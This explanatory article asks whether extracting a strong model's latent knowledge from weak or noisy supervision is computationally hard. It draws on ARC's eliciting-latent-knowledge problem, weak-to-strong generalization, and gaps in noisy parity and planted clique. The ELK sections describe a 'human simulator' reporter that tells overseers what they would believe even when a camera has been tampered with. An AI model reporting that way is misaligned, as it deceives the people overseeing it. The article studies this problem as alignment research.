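# Is it computationally hard to extract a strong model's knowledge from weak signals?

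## What is to be recovered, and what would make it hard

A machine learning model's latent knowledge is information that it computes or uses internally but does not reliably report. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the model to report it. The problem is most pressing when the model is more capable than its supervisor. A person who cannot check a model's answers can still supply labels or judgements for training, but some will be wrong, and the rest will cover only cases that the person understands. The more capable model is called the strong model, and the person or smaller model whose partly wrong labels serve as the signal is called the weak supervisor.

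Statisticians and theoretical computer scientists have studied problems in which the data determine the answer, but no known algorithm finds it in a reasonable time. Much of cryptography relies on such problems. An eavesdropper often has enough information to determine the secret key but no practical way to compute it. Extracting a strong model's knowledge from weak signals could be hard in the same way. It could also fail for reasons unrelated to computing time, or turn out to be easy.

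### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem its usual form. It describes a vault that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. An AI system runs the actuators because the useful combinations are too complicated for a person to follow. Its core is a predictor, a model that predicts the images the camera will show, given the images so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system searches over action sequences and picks one whose predicted images people would rate as good.

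The camera images can look good even when the diamond is gone, because some action sequence might swap in a fake or tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, since otherwise it could not predict what the camera shows afterwards. The argument is strongest when the tampering has observable consequences that the model predicts correctly. They confine themselves to such cases, where the question is a plain one about the physical world, the answer given is unambiguously wrong, and the model has the information to do better.

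The first proposed solution is a reporter, a function trained to answer questions from the model's internal state. Nobody can label the hard cases reliably, so people train the reporter on easy ones. In these, a weak AI runs the vault and a viewer can tell exactly what happened, including any clumsy tampering with the camera. The hope is that a reporter that correctly answers "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in these cases will still do so when the tampering is too subtle for the viewer to detect.

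To test that hope, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by probabilities. The two networks differ. The predictor's variables might record what occupies each point in space, while the human's include one for where the diamond is. Two reporters are then possible:

- The direct translator computes the human's variables from the predictor's. It looks through the coordinates for the diamond and answers according to where it is.
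- The human simulator takes only the images and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

The human simulator and the direct translator both answer "yes" when the diamond is where it seems to be. According to a table in the Alignment Research Center's follow-up post, *ELK prize results*, they differ when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there. The human simulator still answers "yes", but the direct translator answers "no".

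That case never occurs in training. People label only episodes they understand, so their beliefs match the truth, and both reporters have exactly the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Mistaken labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while training penalizes the direct translator for being right. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem arises without them.

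Better labels help only to a limited extent. Someone who plans the tampering could write the labels, since that person knows things a viewer would miss. But a human simulator that checks for every trick a person could have thought of would match those labels too, and would fail only on tricks no person could have thought of. AI assistants that extend human understanding increase the range of tricks people can recognize. Covering every trick this way would mean teaching people everything the predictor has learned, which might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

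Other proposals try to exclude the bad reporter by penalising complexity or computing time. A human simulator has to contain a model of a person, so a penalty on complexity might exclude it. But the direct translator grows more complex as the predictor does, and once the predictor is large enough, the penalty falls more heavily on the translator. Christiano and colleagues saw more promise in a penalty on computing time, because a translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that on some training set this advantage would be enough to favour the translator, and they left the idea open. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

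They count a training method as a failure if anyone can describe one plausible predictor for which it would produce the human simulator, however unlikely that predictor may be. They adopt this standard because a method that works on models of human ability might fail soon after models pass that level, leaving little time to replace it. Their counterexamples therefore provide no estimate of how often elicitation would fail in practice.

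### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Estimates of that kind need experiments, but in 2023 nobody had a model that outperformed people across the board. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They first trained a small model on correct labels for a task and collected its predictions on new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those predictions, errors included. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate how well it could do the task. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the larger model becomes more accurate than the small model that supervised it.

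Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (accuracy after weak training − weak supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after correct training − weak supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, has a PGR of 0 and is the experimental counterpart of the human simulator.

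Burns and colleagues had a reason to expect the strong model to do better than copy its weak supervisor. A model that can write complicated code presumably already represents whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor's labels only have to "elicit what the strong model already knows". On language tasks the method typically recovered about half the gap. They also gave two reasons why their set-up may be too easy. Their strong models had no particular reason to have learned how a small model errs, whereas a future model will probably have a detailed picture of human behaviour and could easily imitate human errors. Their models had also read a great deal of human text about the tasks, so the knowledge was perhaps easier to elicit than superhuman knowledge would be.

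A PGR of 0.5 also leaves open why half of the performance gap was not recovered. The labels might not have distinguished the right answer from the supervisor's habits, or there might have been too few of them. The labels might also have been sufficient, but training could not find the solution they identified.

### Three ways to fail

An answer is identifiable if no wrong answer would fit unlimited data equally well. If it isn't identifiable, neither more data of the same kind nor more computing will help. The extractor needs a different kind of data, or an assumption that favours one answer over the others. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), states the general problem that infinitely many functions can match a training set but differ elsewhere, and the learner's built-in biases determine which one it picks. The choice between the direct translator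 and the human simulator appears to be a failure of identifiability.

An answer can be identifiable but out of reach because there is too little data. It is statistically recoverable if the available data would be enough to find it with unlimited computing time. AISI discusses hidden rewards, which are goals defined on facts about the world that a learner never observes directly. It asks first under what conditions the data identify such a reward, and then how many samples are needed to learn it to a given accuracy.

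Learning theory shows that, in many simple cases, learning doesn't require many examples. Servedio (2025) reviews the standard bound in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. If the true rule is one of N candidates and every label is correct, then (1/ε)(ln N + ln 1/δ) examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that any candidate that fits all of them errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so squaring N only doubles the ln N term. Even the class of all Boolean circuits of moderate size needs only a moderate number of examples.

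But the bound assumes that the learner can find a candidate that fits, and Servedio stresses that this search is often computationally hard. A third kind of failure is therefore possible, in which the learner has enough data but no efficient way to use them. By convention, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, which excludes growth like 2ⁿ. An answer is efficiently recoverable if an efficient algorithm can find it from the available data. A statistical-computational gap is a range of data quantity or signal strength in which an answer is statistically recoverable but not efficiently recoverable. Failures of identifiability and shortages of data are not gaps in this sense.

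Claims that such a gap exists are nearly always conditional. Servedio points out that if P = NP, meaning that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, then there would be a fast way to find a fitting candidate in any reasonable class of rules. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so a proof that learning is computationally hard has to start from an unproved assumption.

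The assumptions come in two strengths. Worst-case hardness means that every efficient algorithm fails on some instance, possibly a very contrived one. Average-case hardness means that efficient algorithms fail on typical instances, drawn at random from a stated distribution. A problem can be hard in the worst case and easy almost always, so average-case hardness is the stronger claim and the one that cryptography needs. (ARC's "worst case" is a different notion. It ranges over the ways in which a predictor might reason, where complexity theory ranges over the inputs to an algorithm.)

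### What the extractor can look at

Whether a search is feasible also depends on what the searcher can see. Four kinds of access matter for elicitation:

- Labels only. The extractor has inputs paired with the weak supervisor's partly wrong answers, and learns from them as if the strong model did not exist.
- The representation, meaning the vector of features that the strong model computes from an input. The extractor can train a simple classifier on it. ARC's reporter has access of this kind.
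- Sampled outputs. The extractor can put questions to the model and read what comes back, perhaps many times over. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short statement of the problem by a research group, describes some version of asking the model what it thinks as the most common approach.
- The weights, the numbers that define the model. Anyone who holds them can compute the representation and the outputs, so they contain all the information that the other kinds of access to the model could give. Making sense of them is another matter.

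Some experiments do not fit into a single category. Burns and colleagues had the weights of their strong models but used them only as the starting point for further training, without trying to interpret them.

### Ten bits out of a thousand

The standard example of a gap under the poorest kind of access, labels only, is the parity problem. The parity of a set of bits is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. Suppose that each input is a random string of 1,000 bits, that someone has secretly chosen 10 positions, and that the label is the parity of the bits in those positions, except that noise flips 10% of the labels at random. The task is to find the 10 positions, which stand in for the strong model's knowledge, while the noisy labels stand in for the weak supervisor's. Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's errors are much harder to deal with than uniform noise, because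 they depend on the input.

Recovering the right 10 positions out of 1,000 is statistically easy, because it takes only a few hundred labels. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the positions, so naming one choice takes about 78 bits of information. A label that is wrong 10% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits, so any method, however slow, needs at least roughly 150 labels. Somewhat more labels make recovery reliable. With 250, the true set agrees with about 225 of them and a typical wrong set with about 125, and the chance that even one wrong set agrees with 210 or more is under one in ten thousand.

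The naive way to use those labels is to try every set and keep the one that agrees with them most often. At a billion sets per second, this takes about eight million years. Gradually improving a guess doesn't work either, because a set with nine of the ten positions right agrees with the labels half the time, exactly like a set with none right.

The problem is easy without noise. Each label is then a linear equation modulo 2 in 1,000 unknowns, one for each position, and about 1,000 labels determine them all. Gaussian elimination solves the system by adding equations together to remove one unknown at a time. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives the number of steps as on the order of md² for m equations in d unknowns. Here that is about a billion steps, which take an ordinary computer seconds.

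Noise ruins this method because adding equations also adds their errors. A single label is right 90% of the time, but the sum of 100 labels is right with a probability only about 10⁻¹⁰ above one half, and elimination adds hundreds of labels. The alternative of picking 1,000 labels and hoping that all are correct has about a 2 in 10⁴⁶ chance of success.

The general problem is learning parity with noise (LPN). The secret s is a uniformly random string of d bits. The learner receives pairs (x, ⟨s, x⟩ + e), with addition modulo 2. Here x is another uniformly random d-bit string, ⟨s, x⟩ is the parity of the bits of x where s has a 1, and the error e equals 1 with a fixed probability below one half. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual hardness assumption, that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers s with constant probability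 for all sufficiently large d. This is an average-case assumption, since both the secret and the inputs are random. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026), call it a central open question whether it can be based on a worst-case assumption. Researchers have done this for the related problem of learning with errors, where the equations hold modulo a larger number and each has a small error.

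The example above is a variant in which the secret has few 1s. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) distinguishes it from "sparse LPN", in which the inputs have few 1s, and notes that a sparse secret makes recovery easier. If the number of hidden positions, k, stays at 10 while the string length n grows, trying every set takes time of order n¹⁰, which is polynomial. The problem becomes hard in the formal sense when k grows too. Going from 10 hidden positions to 20 in a string of 1,000 raises the information limit from about 150 labels to about 260 and multiplies the number of candidate sets by more than 10¹⁸.

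Some methods are faster than trying every secret, but their running times still show this kind of growth. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), when k is small compared with n, no known algorithm brings the exponent below the order of k, even with unlimited examples. For a secret of any size, Servedio gives the best known running time as 2 to the power of order n/log n, a modest improvement on trying all 2ⁿ secrets. As of September 2026, *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still listed learning parity under random label noise in polynomial time as an open problem.

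Small changes to the example produce the other kinds of failure. With only 100 noisy labels, the extractor has at most 53 of the 78 bits it needs, and tens of millions of sets remain about as plausible as the true one, however much computing is done. If instead bits 17 and 18 are equal in every training input, and the secret set contains position 17 but not 18, then the set with 18 in place of 17 gives identical labels however many training inputs there are. The two sets give different labels only on inputs where those bits differ. In the same way, training labels can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, because truth and human belief never differ in the episodes that people can label.

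Letting the extractor choose the inputs can remove the computational obstacle. It can submit a string with a single 1, and the label, apart from noise, shows whether that position belongs to the secret set. If the noise is drawn afresh each time, asking about each position 21 times and taking the majority answer finds the whole set with a failure rate of about one in a thousand. For 1,000 positions, this takes 21,000 questions and almost no computation.

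## Proofs that hidden structure can be present but infeasible to find

Gaps like the one in noisy parity also appear in problems about networks, clusters and correlated data, so arithmetic modulo 2 is not their only source. Planted clique is the most studied of these problems.

### Forty vertices among ten thousand

Suppose we build a graph on n points, called vertices, by tossing a fair coin for each pair to decide whether an edge joins them. We then plant a clique, a set in which every two vertices share an edge, by picking k vertices at random and adding every missing edge among them. Someone who sees only the finished graph can attempt detection, which means deciding whether a clique was planted, or recovery, which means identifying the k vertices.

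Wein (2025) explains in the survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* that the largest clique in an ordinary random graph has close to 2 log₂ n vertices. Anyone with unlimited time can find a slightly larger planted clique by checking sets of vertices one by one. For n = 10,000 the formula gives about 27, but smaller corrections still matter at that size, and the largest clique arising by chance almost always has 21 vertices. A planted clique of 40 is unmistakable once found, because the expected number of cliques that size arising by chance is about 10⁻¹²³.

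Known efficient algorithms need a clique of about √n vertices, which is 100 here. The simplest method counts all the edges in the graph. A set of 40 vertices contains 780 pairs, and about half of them already had an edge, so planting the clique adds about 390 edges. The total in a graph with no planted clique has a standard deviation of about 3,500, so someone who uses the count to guess whether a clique was planted is right about 52% of the time. Counting the edges at each vertex doesn't help either. Each clique member gains about 20 edges, while the best-connected of 10,000 vertices has nearly 200 more than average by chance.

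Better algorithms combine many faint signals. Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov (1998), in *Finding a Large Hidden Clique in a Random Graph*, used an eigenvector of the adjacency matrix, the table that records which vertices share an edge, to recover cliques of at least 10√n vertices. They also showed how to find smaller cliques by guessing a few members and keeping only the vertices that share an edge with all of them. If the guess is right, this keeps the rest of the clique, while each guessed vertex removes about half of the remaining vertices outside it.

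Kunisky and Mao (2026) calculate in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* that each extra guessed vertex multiplies the running time by about √n and lets the method find cliques smaller by a factor of √2. Their algorithm finds cliques larger than 0.332√n in roughly the time it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices. With enough guesses, it can therefore find cliques whose size is any fixed fraction of √n in polynomial time, though the power of n rises as the fraction falls. If the clique size k shrinks relative to √n as n grows, the number of guesses has to grow too, and the running time can reach n raised to a multiple of log n. This is called quasi-polynomial time, which is far less than exponential time but outgrows every fixed power of n. Exhaustive search over sets of about 2 log₂ n vertices also takes quasi-polynomial time.

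The planted clique conjecture states that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a planted clique of k vertices among n when k is n^(1/2−ε) for some fixed ε above zero. It concerns how the difficulty grows with n, so a single small case can mislead. A clique of 40 in 10,000 vertices is both 0.4√n and about n^0.4. It can be found by search, because about 17 million random triples are enough to expect one inside the clique. If k grows as n^0.4, then at n = 10¹² the clique has about 63,000 vertices, while √n is a million. A searcher would then need to guess about eight members correctly, which takes more than 10⁵⁷ attempts.

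No one has refuted the planted clique conjecture. In November 2026, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, by Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, presented a public-key encryption scheme whose security relies on a strengthened form of the conjecture and an assumption about noisy linear equations.

### Translating one random problem into another

A proof of the conjecture would also settle whether P equals NP, so researchers look for weaker evidence. Computer scientists traditionally use a reduction, which translates instances of one problem into instances of another, so that an efficient algorithm for the second problem would also solve the first. Reductions between random problems are harder to build because an algorithm that works on typical instances may fail on unusual ones. The translation must therefore produce the right distribution of instances as well as the right hidden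 structure.

Sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is a standard example. Each sample has n coordinates, and the samples have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + β. That direction involves only k of the coordinates, and the task is to find it. According to Wein, when the number of samples is proportional to n and k is about √n, a search with unlimited computing time succeeds once β is well above n^(−1/4), while the known efficient algorithms work only when β is around 1 or more. For n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the gap is between β = 0.1 and β = 1.

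Berthet and Rigollet linked this gap to the planted clique problem in 2013. Their reduction treats some of the graph's vertices as samples and others as coordinates, with +1 for an edge and −1 for no edge, then flips the signs of whole rows at random so that every coordinate averages zero. The entries in an ordinary vertex's row are unrelated, but in a clique member's row, the entries for other clique members all have the same sign. Those few coordinates therefore vary together, creating a sparse direction of higher variance. An efficient algorithm that detected this direction would also detect the clique.

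Their translation reached only a harder version of sparse PCA, in which an algorithm must handle a range of distributions, and did not produce the standard Gaussian data (Brennan and Bresler, 2020, *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*). Another early reduction gave a tight bound at only one combination of sparsity and signal strength. Later reductions overcame both limits.

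Brennan and Bresler also describe translations that look sound but prove little. Deleting most edges at random turns planted clique into the problem of finding a dense patch in a sparse graph, but it weakens the signal too much to show that cases near the real threshold are hard. The difficulty must also come from the hidden clique rather than from the translation. Suppose the target problem involves data with some corrupted samples, and the translation does the corrupting. Whoever runs it knows which samples are bad and could give the algorithm that information, which leaves a problem with no gap.

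A successful reduction rules out every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has invented, but only if the starting conjecture is true. The other kinds of evidence for hardness don't depend on a conjecture, but they rule out only some algorithms.

### Algorithms that see only averages

A statistical query algorithm can access the data only by specifying functions and receiving their averages over the examples, each with an arbitrary error up to some tolerance. Researchers prove lower bounds by showing that most queries have nearly the same answer whatever the hidden structure is.

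The earlier parity problem, with its 2.6 × 10²³ candidate sets of 10 positions, shows how this works. For any one query, the squared correlations with the candidates' parities add up to at most 1, by a basic fact of Fourier analysis. If the tolerance is 0.001, about the accuracy that a million examples would give, at most a million candidates can have a correlation large enough to notice. For all the others, the average that purely random labels would produce is an acceptable answer. Each query therefore eliminates at most a million candidates, and finding the secret takes more than 10¹⁷ queries.

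The planted clique problem provides a single graph instead of a stream of examples. In *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2017) therefore studied a two-sided version in which each example records one vertex's edges to a second set of vertices. They proved a nearly optimal lower bound for statistical algorithms, which again gives a threshold of about √n. They note that this class includes, or has counterparts for, most methods used in practice, such as local search, simulated annealing and the standard iterative methods for convex optimization.

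These bounds are theorems, but Wein explains that they rule out only the standard argument for why gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, would work, and that an algorithm with access to the actual samples could still succeed. For example, the parity bound holds even when the labels have no noise, although Gaussian elimination then solves the problem easily by combining individual examples. Researchers nonetheless commonly cite these bounds as ruling out gradient descent itself.

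### Tests built from small patterns

Low-degree bounds apply directly to a single graph. Write +1 for each pair of vertices with an edge and −1 for each pair without one. A low-degree polynomial test multiplies small groups of these numbers, adds the products with chosen weights, and compares the total with a cutoff. The degree is the largest number of pairs in any product. Counting edges has degree 1, and a test that multiplies the three numbers for every set of three vertices has degree 3. A test succeeds if planting shifts its average by much more than its standard deviation.

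Planting a 40-vertex clique in a graph of 10,000 vertices shifts the edge total by 0.11 standard deviations. The clique's 9,880 triangles each add 1 to the triangle total, which has a standard deviation of about 408,000, so the triangle total shifts by only 0.024 standard deviations.

Larger patterns keep losing ground for a while. Take the best weighted combination of all patterns on v vertices and square the shift, measured in standard deviations. The result is at most roughly

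(k²/n)^v × 2^(v(v−1)/2) ÷ v!

When k is below √n, the factor (k²/n)^v shrinks as v grows. The power of 2, which counts the ways to draw a pattern on v vertices, outweighs this factor only once v reaches order log n. Patterns of that size can have on the order of (log n)² edges, so a test needs about that degree to have a chance of succeeding. Wein reports the precise theorem that if k = n^a with a below 1/2, polynomials of degree up to nearly (log n)² fail even at weak detection. If a is above 1/2, counting edges is enough for detection.

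Failure at that degree is significant because polynomials of much lower degree can imitate many of the best algorithms, including those based on eigenvalues. Repeatedly multiplying a matrix by itself amplifies its largest eigenvalue, and if the eigenvalue that carries the signal exceeds the rest by a fixed percentage, it dominates after on the order of log n multiplications. Researchers therefore take failure at degrees well above log n as a sign that every polynomial-time algorithm fails, though this inference is a conjecture with known exceptions. Higher degrees also seem to correspond to longer running times. For example, when the hidden direction in sparse PCA is too faint to show in the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, the best known algorithms take time exponential in about k²/n, and tests of degree well below k²/n fail.

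### Partial success

A gap would matter less if an efficient algorithm could find the clique occasionally or find part of it. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, proved that for planted clique these weaker goals are mostly no easier. If a polynomial-time algorithm finds cliques of size n^(1/2−α), for some positive α, with probability only 1/n³, then another finds them with an exponentially small chance of failure, though possibly for a smaller α, meaning larger cliques. Reliable detection is equivalent to recovery in the same sense. Efficiently finding even a fragment of slightly more than 2 log₂ n vertices, with non-negligible probability, would refute the planted clique conjecture.

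Shimizu's explanatory note, also called *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, describes the proof's two constructions. One embeds the graph at random in a somewhat larger random graph and runs the unreliable algorithm on the result. If the output isn't a clique of the right size, it tries again with a new embedding. Failed attempts do no harm because checking a clique is quick. The other, for detection, runs the algorithm on many random subsets of the vertices and takes a majority vote.

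Hirahara and Shimizu also show that planted clique is equivalent to the worst-case problem of finding a large clique in a nearly incompressible graph, meaning one that no computer program much shorter than the graph can print. Finding a large clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, even approximately, but the NP-hardness results don't show that the problem stays hard on nearly incompressible graphs. The conjecture therefore remains a stronger assumption than the usual worst-case ones.

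Counting edges is an efficient test that detects a planted clique slightly better than guessing, with an advantage of order k²/n. Hirahara and Shimizu proved that, under the planted clique conjecture, no efficient test can improve on this by a factor that grows like a power of n. *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (Nagda and Raghavendra, 2025) sharpened this result. It proved that, under the same conjecture, no efficient test beats the best polynomial of a sufficiently large constant degree by more than a factor that tends to 1, and edge counting already reaches that limit. For this problem, extending the limit from polynomials to all efficient algorithms therefore requires no assumption beyond the planted clique conjecture.

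They also found a better way to hide the clique than choosing its location uniformly at random. For any power n^k, they construct another distribution of graphs with equally large cliques. Under the same conjecture, every efficient test has an advantage smaller than 1/n^k on this distribution.

### What a leak is worth

So far the searcher has had no information about which vertices are in the clique. A weak supervisor usually has some information about the answer, and whether that information removes the gap depends more on its kind than on its amount.

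In the earlier graph with 10¹² vertices and a clique of 63,000, learning eight members of the clique makes the rest feasible to find. Only about 3.9 billion outsiders share an edge with all eight, and known efficient algorithms can find a clique whose size is about the square root of the number of vertices, here about 62,500. With 40 names, about one outsider remains, so the searcher can read off nearly the whole clique. In general, about 2α log₂ n names are enough for a clique of size n^(1/2−α) in a graph with n vertices. *Low-degree Security of the Planted Random Subgraph Problem* (2024) finds a similar limit when the hidden structure is a random pattern of edges that the searcher knows in advance. About log n leaked vertices make detection possible with a constant advantage over guessing, because the searcher can look for another vertex whose edges to the leaked ones match the pattern.

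Other leaks seem to leave the gap unchanged. Brennan and Bresler use the term secret leakage for cases where the clique comes from a known distribution narrower than the uniform one. For example, someone might divide the vertices into k equal groups and reveal that the clique has exactly one member in each. Brennan and Bresler conjecture that efficient algorithms still need the clique to have about √n vertices, and support this with low-degree and statistical query bounds. They make similar conjectures for bipartite graphs, where edges run only between two sets of vertices, and for hypergraphs, where each edge joins three or more vertices.

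The harmless leak gives away many more bits than the other one. In the example above, specifying the clique takes about 1.6 million bits. Revealing the groups, which is harmless, gives away about 91,000 of them, while naming eight members gives away about 190.

Brennan and Bresler's conjecture helps explain the difference. Its main condition is that two cliques drawn independently from the distribution given the leak rarely overlap by much. On average, two random cliques share k²/n members, whether or not the searcher knows the groups. The same quantity makes small patterns uninformative in the low-degree calculation. Once the searcher knows eight members, however, any two remaining candidates share at least those eight. Nobody has proved that planted clique stays hard under the group leak, whereas cryptographers have proved that learning with errors stays hard under some leakage.

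Giving the same distribution in another form can matter as much as a leak. Havlicek, Docter and Khot (2026), in *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements*, consider a quantum state that holds all possible graphs in superposition, weighted by their probabilities. If no clique is planted, applying one standard operation for each pair of vertices turns this state into all zeros with certainty. If the graphs contain a planted clique of size somewhat above 2 log₂ n, the result is almost never all zeros. One such state is therefore enough to detect the clique in about n² steps, while nobody knows an efficient quantum algorithm that detects it from a single ordinary graph in the hard range.

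Revealed labels are closer to what a supervisor provides. In the stochastic block model, a standard model of communities in a network, n nodes belong to k equal clusters. Two nodes share an edge with probability a/n if they are in the same cluster and b/n otherwise. The task is to recover the clusters better than chance. *Global and Local Information in Clustering Labeled Block Models* (Kanade, Mossel and Schramm, 2014) studies this task when the true clusters of a small random fraction of the nodes are also revealed.

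With two clusters, recovery is impossible when (a − b)² is below 2(a + b), even with a vanishingly small fraction of the labels. Efficient algorithms already succeed without labels just above that threshold, so there was no computational gap for labels to remove. The labels do make recovery simpler, because they allow an algorithm that looks only at each node's neighbourhood to work. No such algorithm can beat chance without them.

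With many clusters, there does appear to be a gap between what efficient algorithms and unlimited search can recover without labels. Physicists conjectured that efficient recovery without labels requires (a − b)² to exceed k(a + (k − 1)b), while unlimited search succeeds somewhat below that. Kanade and colleagues proved that if any fixed fraction of labels is revealed, however small, a fast local algorithm beats chance once a − b exceeds k by any fixed percentage, provided that there are enough clusters. If a − b is less than k, a vanishing fraction of labels can't make recovery possible by any method. With 100 clusters and b = 10, for example, the conjectured threshold for a − b without labels is about 370, while the threshold with labels, in the limit of many clusters, is k, or 100.

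The algorithm explores outward from an unlabelled node to a fixed distance, within which the network looks like a tree. It then searches for two revealed nodes that have the same label and lie on different branches from the starting node. When there are many clusters, such a match rarely happens by chance, so the starting node probably has that label too. The smaller the fraction of labels revealed, the more clusters the algorithm needs. If the number of clusters stays fixed while that fraction shrinks towards zero, work in statistical physics suggests that the labels give no advantage.

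The proof also relies on every revealed label being correct. Kanade and colleagues consider a noisier supervisor, who labels every node but gives the true cluster only with a small probability and otherwise picks one at random. Most of their results extend easily to this case, but the proof for many clusters does not, and they left open whether such labels would still let an efficient algorithm work below the conjectured threshold.

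## A theorem on how label quality sets the gap

Kanade and colleagues left open whether mostly random labels can close a computational gap in network clustering. *More Supervision, Less Computation* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studies a different task, telling two overlapping classes of data apart, and shows how the gap there depends on the share of labels that are correct.

### Two classes and an unreliable label

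Each data point consists of d numbers and belongs to class 0 or class 1 with equal probability. Each class has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean, and the two share a covariance matrix Σ, which the learner knows. The means differ in at most s of the d coordinates, but the learner doesn't know which ones.

The learner receives n points with labels. With probability α a label is the true class, and otherwise it is the result of a coin toss. A label is therefore correct with probability (1 + α)/2, so α = 1 means clean labels and α = 0 means worthless ones. (One sentence in the paper's description of the set-up swaps these two cases, but its formulas follow this convention.)

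The signal strength is γ = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₀ and μ₁ are the class means. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, γ is the squared distance between the means. At γ = 1, even someone who knew both means would classify only about 69% of points correctly.

Yi and colleagues study detection, which means deciding whether the means differ at all. Estimating the difference accurately is at least as hard, since a good enough estimate would also settle whether there is one. Ignoring constant factors, detection requires γ to exceed

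- min(√(s log d / n), s log d / (α²n)) for any algorithm
- min(√(s²/n), s log d / (α²n)) for an efficient algorithm.

An algorithm is "efficient" here if the number of statistical queries it makes is at most polynomial in d, however long each takes to compute. Each answer may be off by about as much as an average over n real examples would be. Like other statistical query lower bounds, this one doesn't depend on a hardness conjecture, but it doesn't cover algorithms that work with individual examples.

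### Where the terms come from

Suppose the coordinates are independent with variance 1 and the difference between the means is spread evenly over the relevant coordinates, so the means differ by √(γ/s) in each one.

A simple way to use the labels is to average the points labelled 1, subtract the average of those labelled 0, and look for coordinates where the difference is far from zero. Wrong labels mix the classes, which shrinks the difference in each relevant coordinate to α√(γ/s). The largest chance fluctuation among d coordinates is of order √(log d / n), so the relevant coordinates can be detected once α√(γ/s) exceeds this, or roughly when γ exceeds s log d / (α²n). In effect, n noisy labels are as useful as α²n clean ones. At 60% accuracy, α is 0.2, so 100,000 noisy labels are as useful as 4,000 clean ones. The same term appears in both thresholds because the method is fast.

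A learner can also ignore the labels. When the data come from two separated classes, the variance along the line joining their means is γ/4 higher than it would be for a single class. With unlimited time, the learner can examine every set of s coordinates and find the direction with the highest variance. Chance alone raises this maximum by an amount of order √(s log d / n), which gives the first term for arbitrary algorithms.

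Checking the variance of each coordinate separately is much faster. But each relevant coordinate has only γ/(4s) of extra variance, and chance fluctuations are again of order √(log d / n), so γ has to reach about √(s² log d / n). A method by Deshpande and Montanari (2014) that also uses the covariances between pairs of coordinates lowers this requirement to √(s²/n).

In *Computational lower bounds in latent models*, Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2025) interpret √(s²/n) as the signal needed to find the relevant coordinates before sorting the points into classes. Finding them after the points are sorted takes much less signal, of order s/n. An exhaustive search can exploit this by trying each set of coordinates jointly with each way of sorting the points, but efficient algorithms apparently have to find the coordinates first.

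The lower bound depends on how similar the data look for two different sets of relevant coordinates. When the sets have a small overlap, the similarity has two parts: one proportional to α² times the overlap, which comes from the labels, and one proportional to the square of the overlap, which remains even if the labels carry no information. Two random sets share s²/d coordinates on average, which corresponds to k²/n in the planted clique problem. If s²/d is far below 1, a single query can tell the data apart from data with no difference between the classes for only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

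### A million coordinates

Take d = 10⁶ coordinates, of which s = 1,000 are relevant, and n = 10⁵ labelled points. The number of possible sets of relevant coordinates is then about 10³⁴³². Using natural logarithms and ignoring constants, the thresholds for γ are:

| Labels correct | Any algorithm | Efficient algorithms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1 |
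| 80% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.86 | 2.3 |
| 65% | 0.37 | 1.54 | 4.1 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 3.16 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 3.16 | 8.5 |

The gap appears when label accuracy falls below about 80%. At that point α is 0.61, so about 61,000 labels are uncorrupted and half of the other 39,000 are correct by chance. An exhaustive search can detect signals just as weak without using any labels. Between 80% and 60%, better labels lower the threshold only for efficient algorithms. Below about 60%, they lower neither threshold, and the gap is at its maximum, a factor of √(s/log d), or about 8.5. For a fixed signal strength, an efficient algorithm then needs about 72 times as much data as an exhaustive search.

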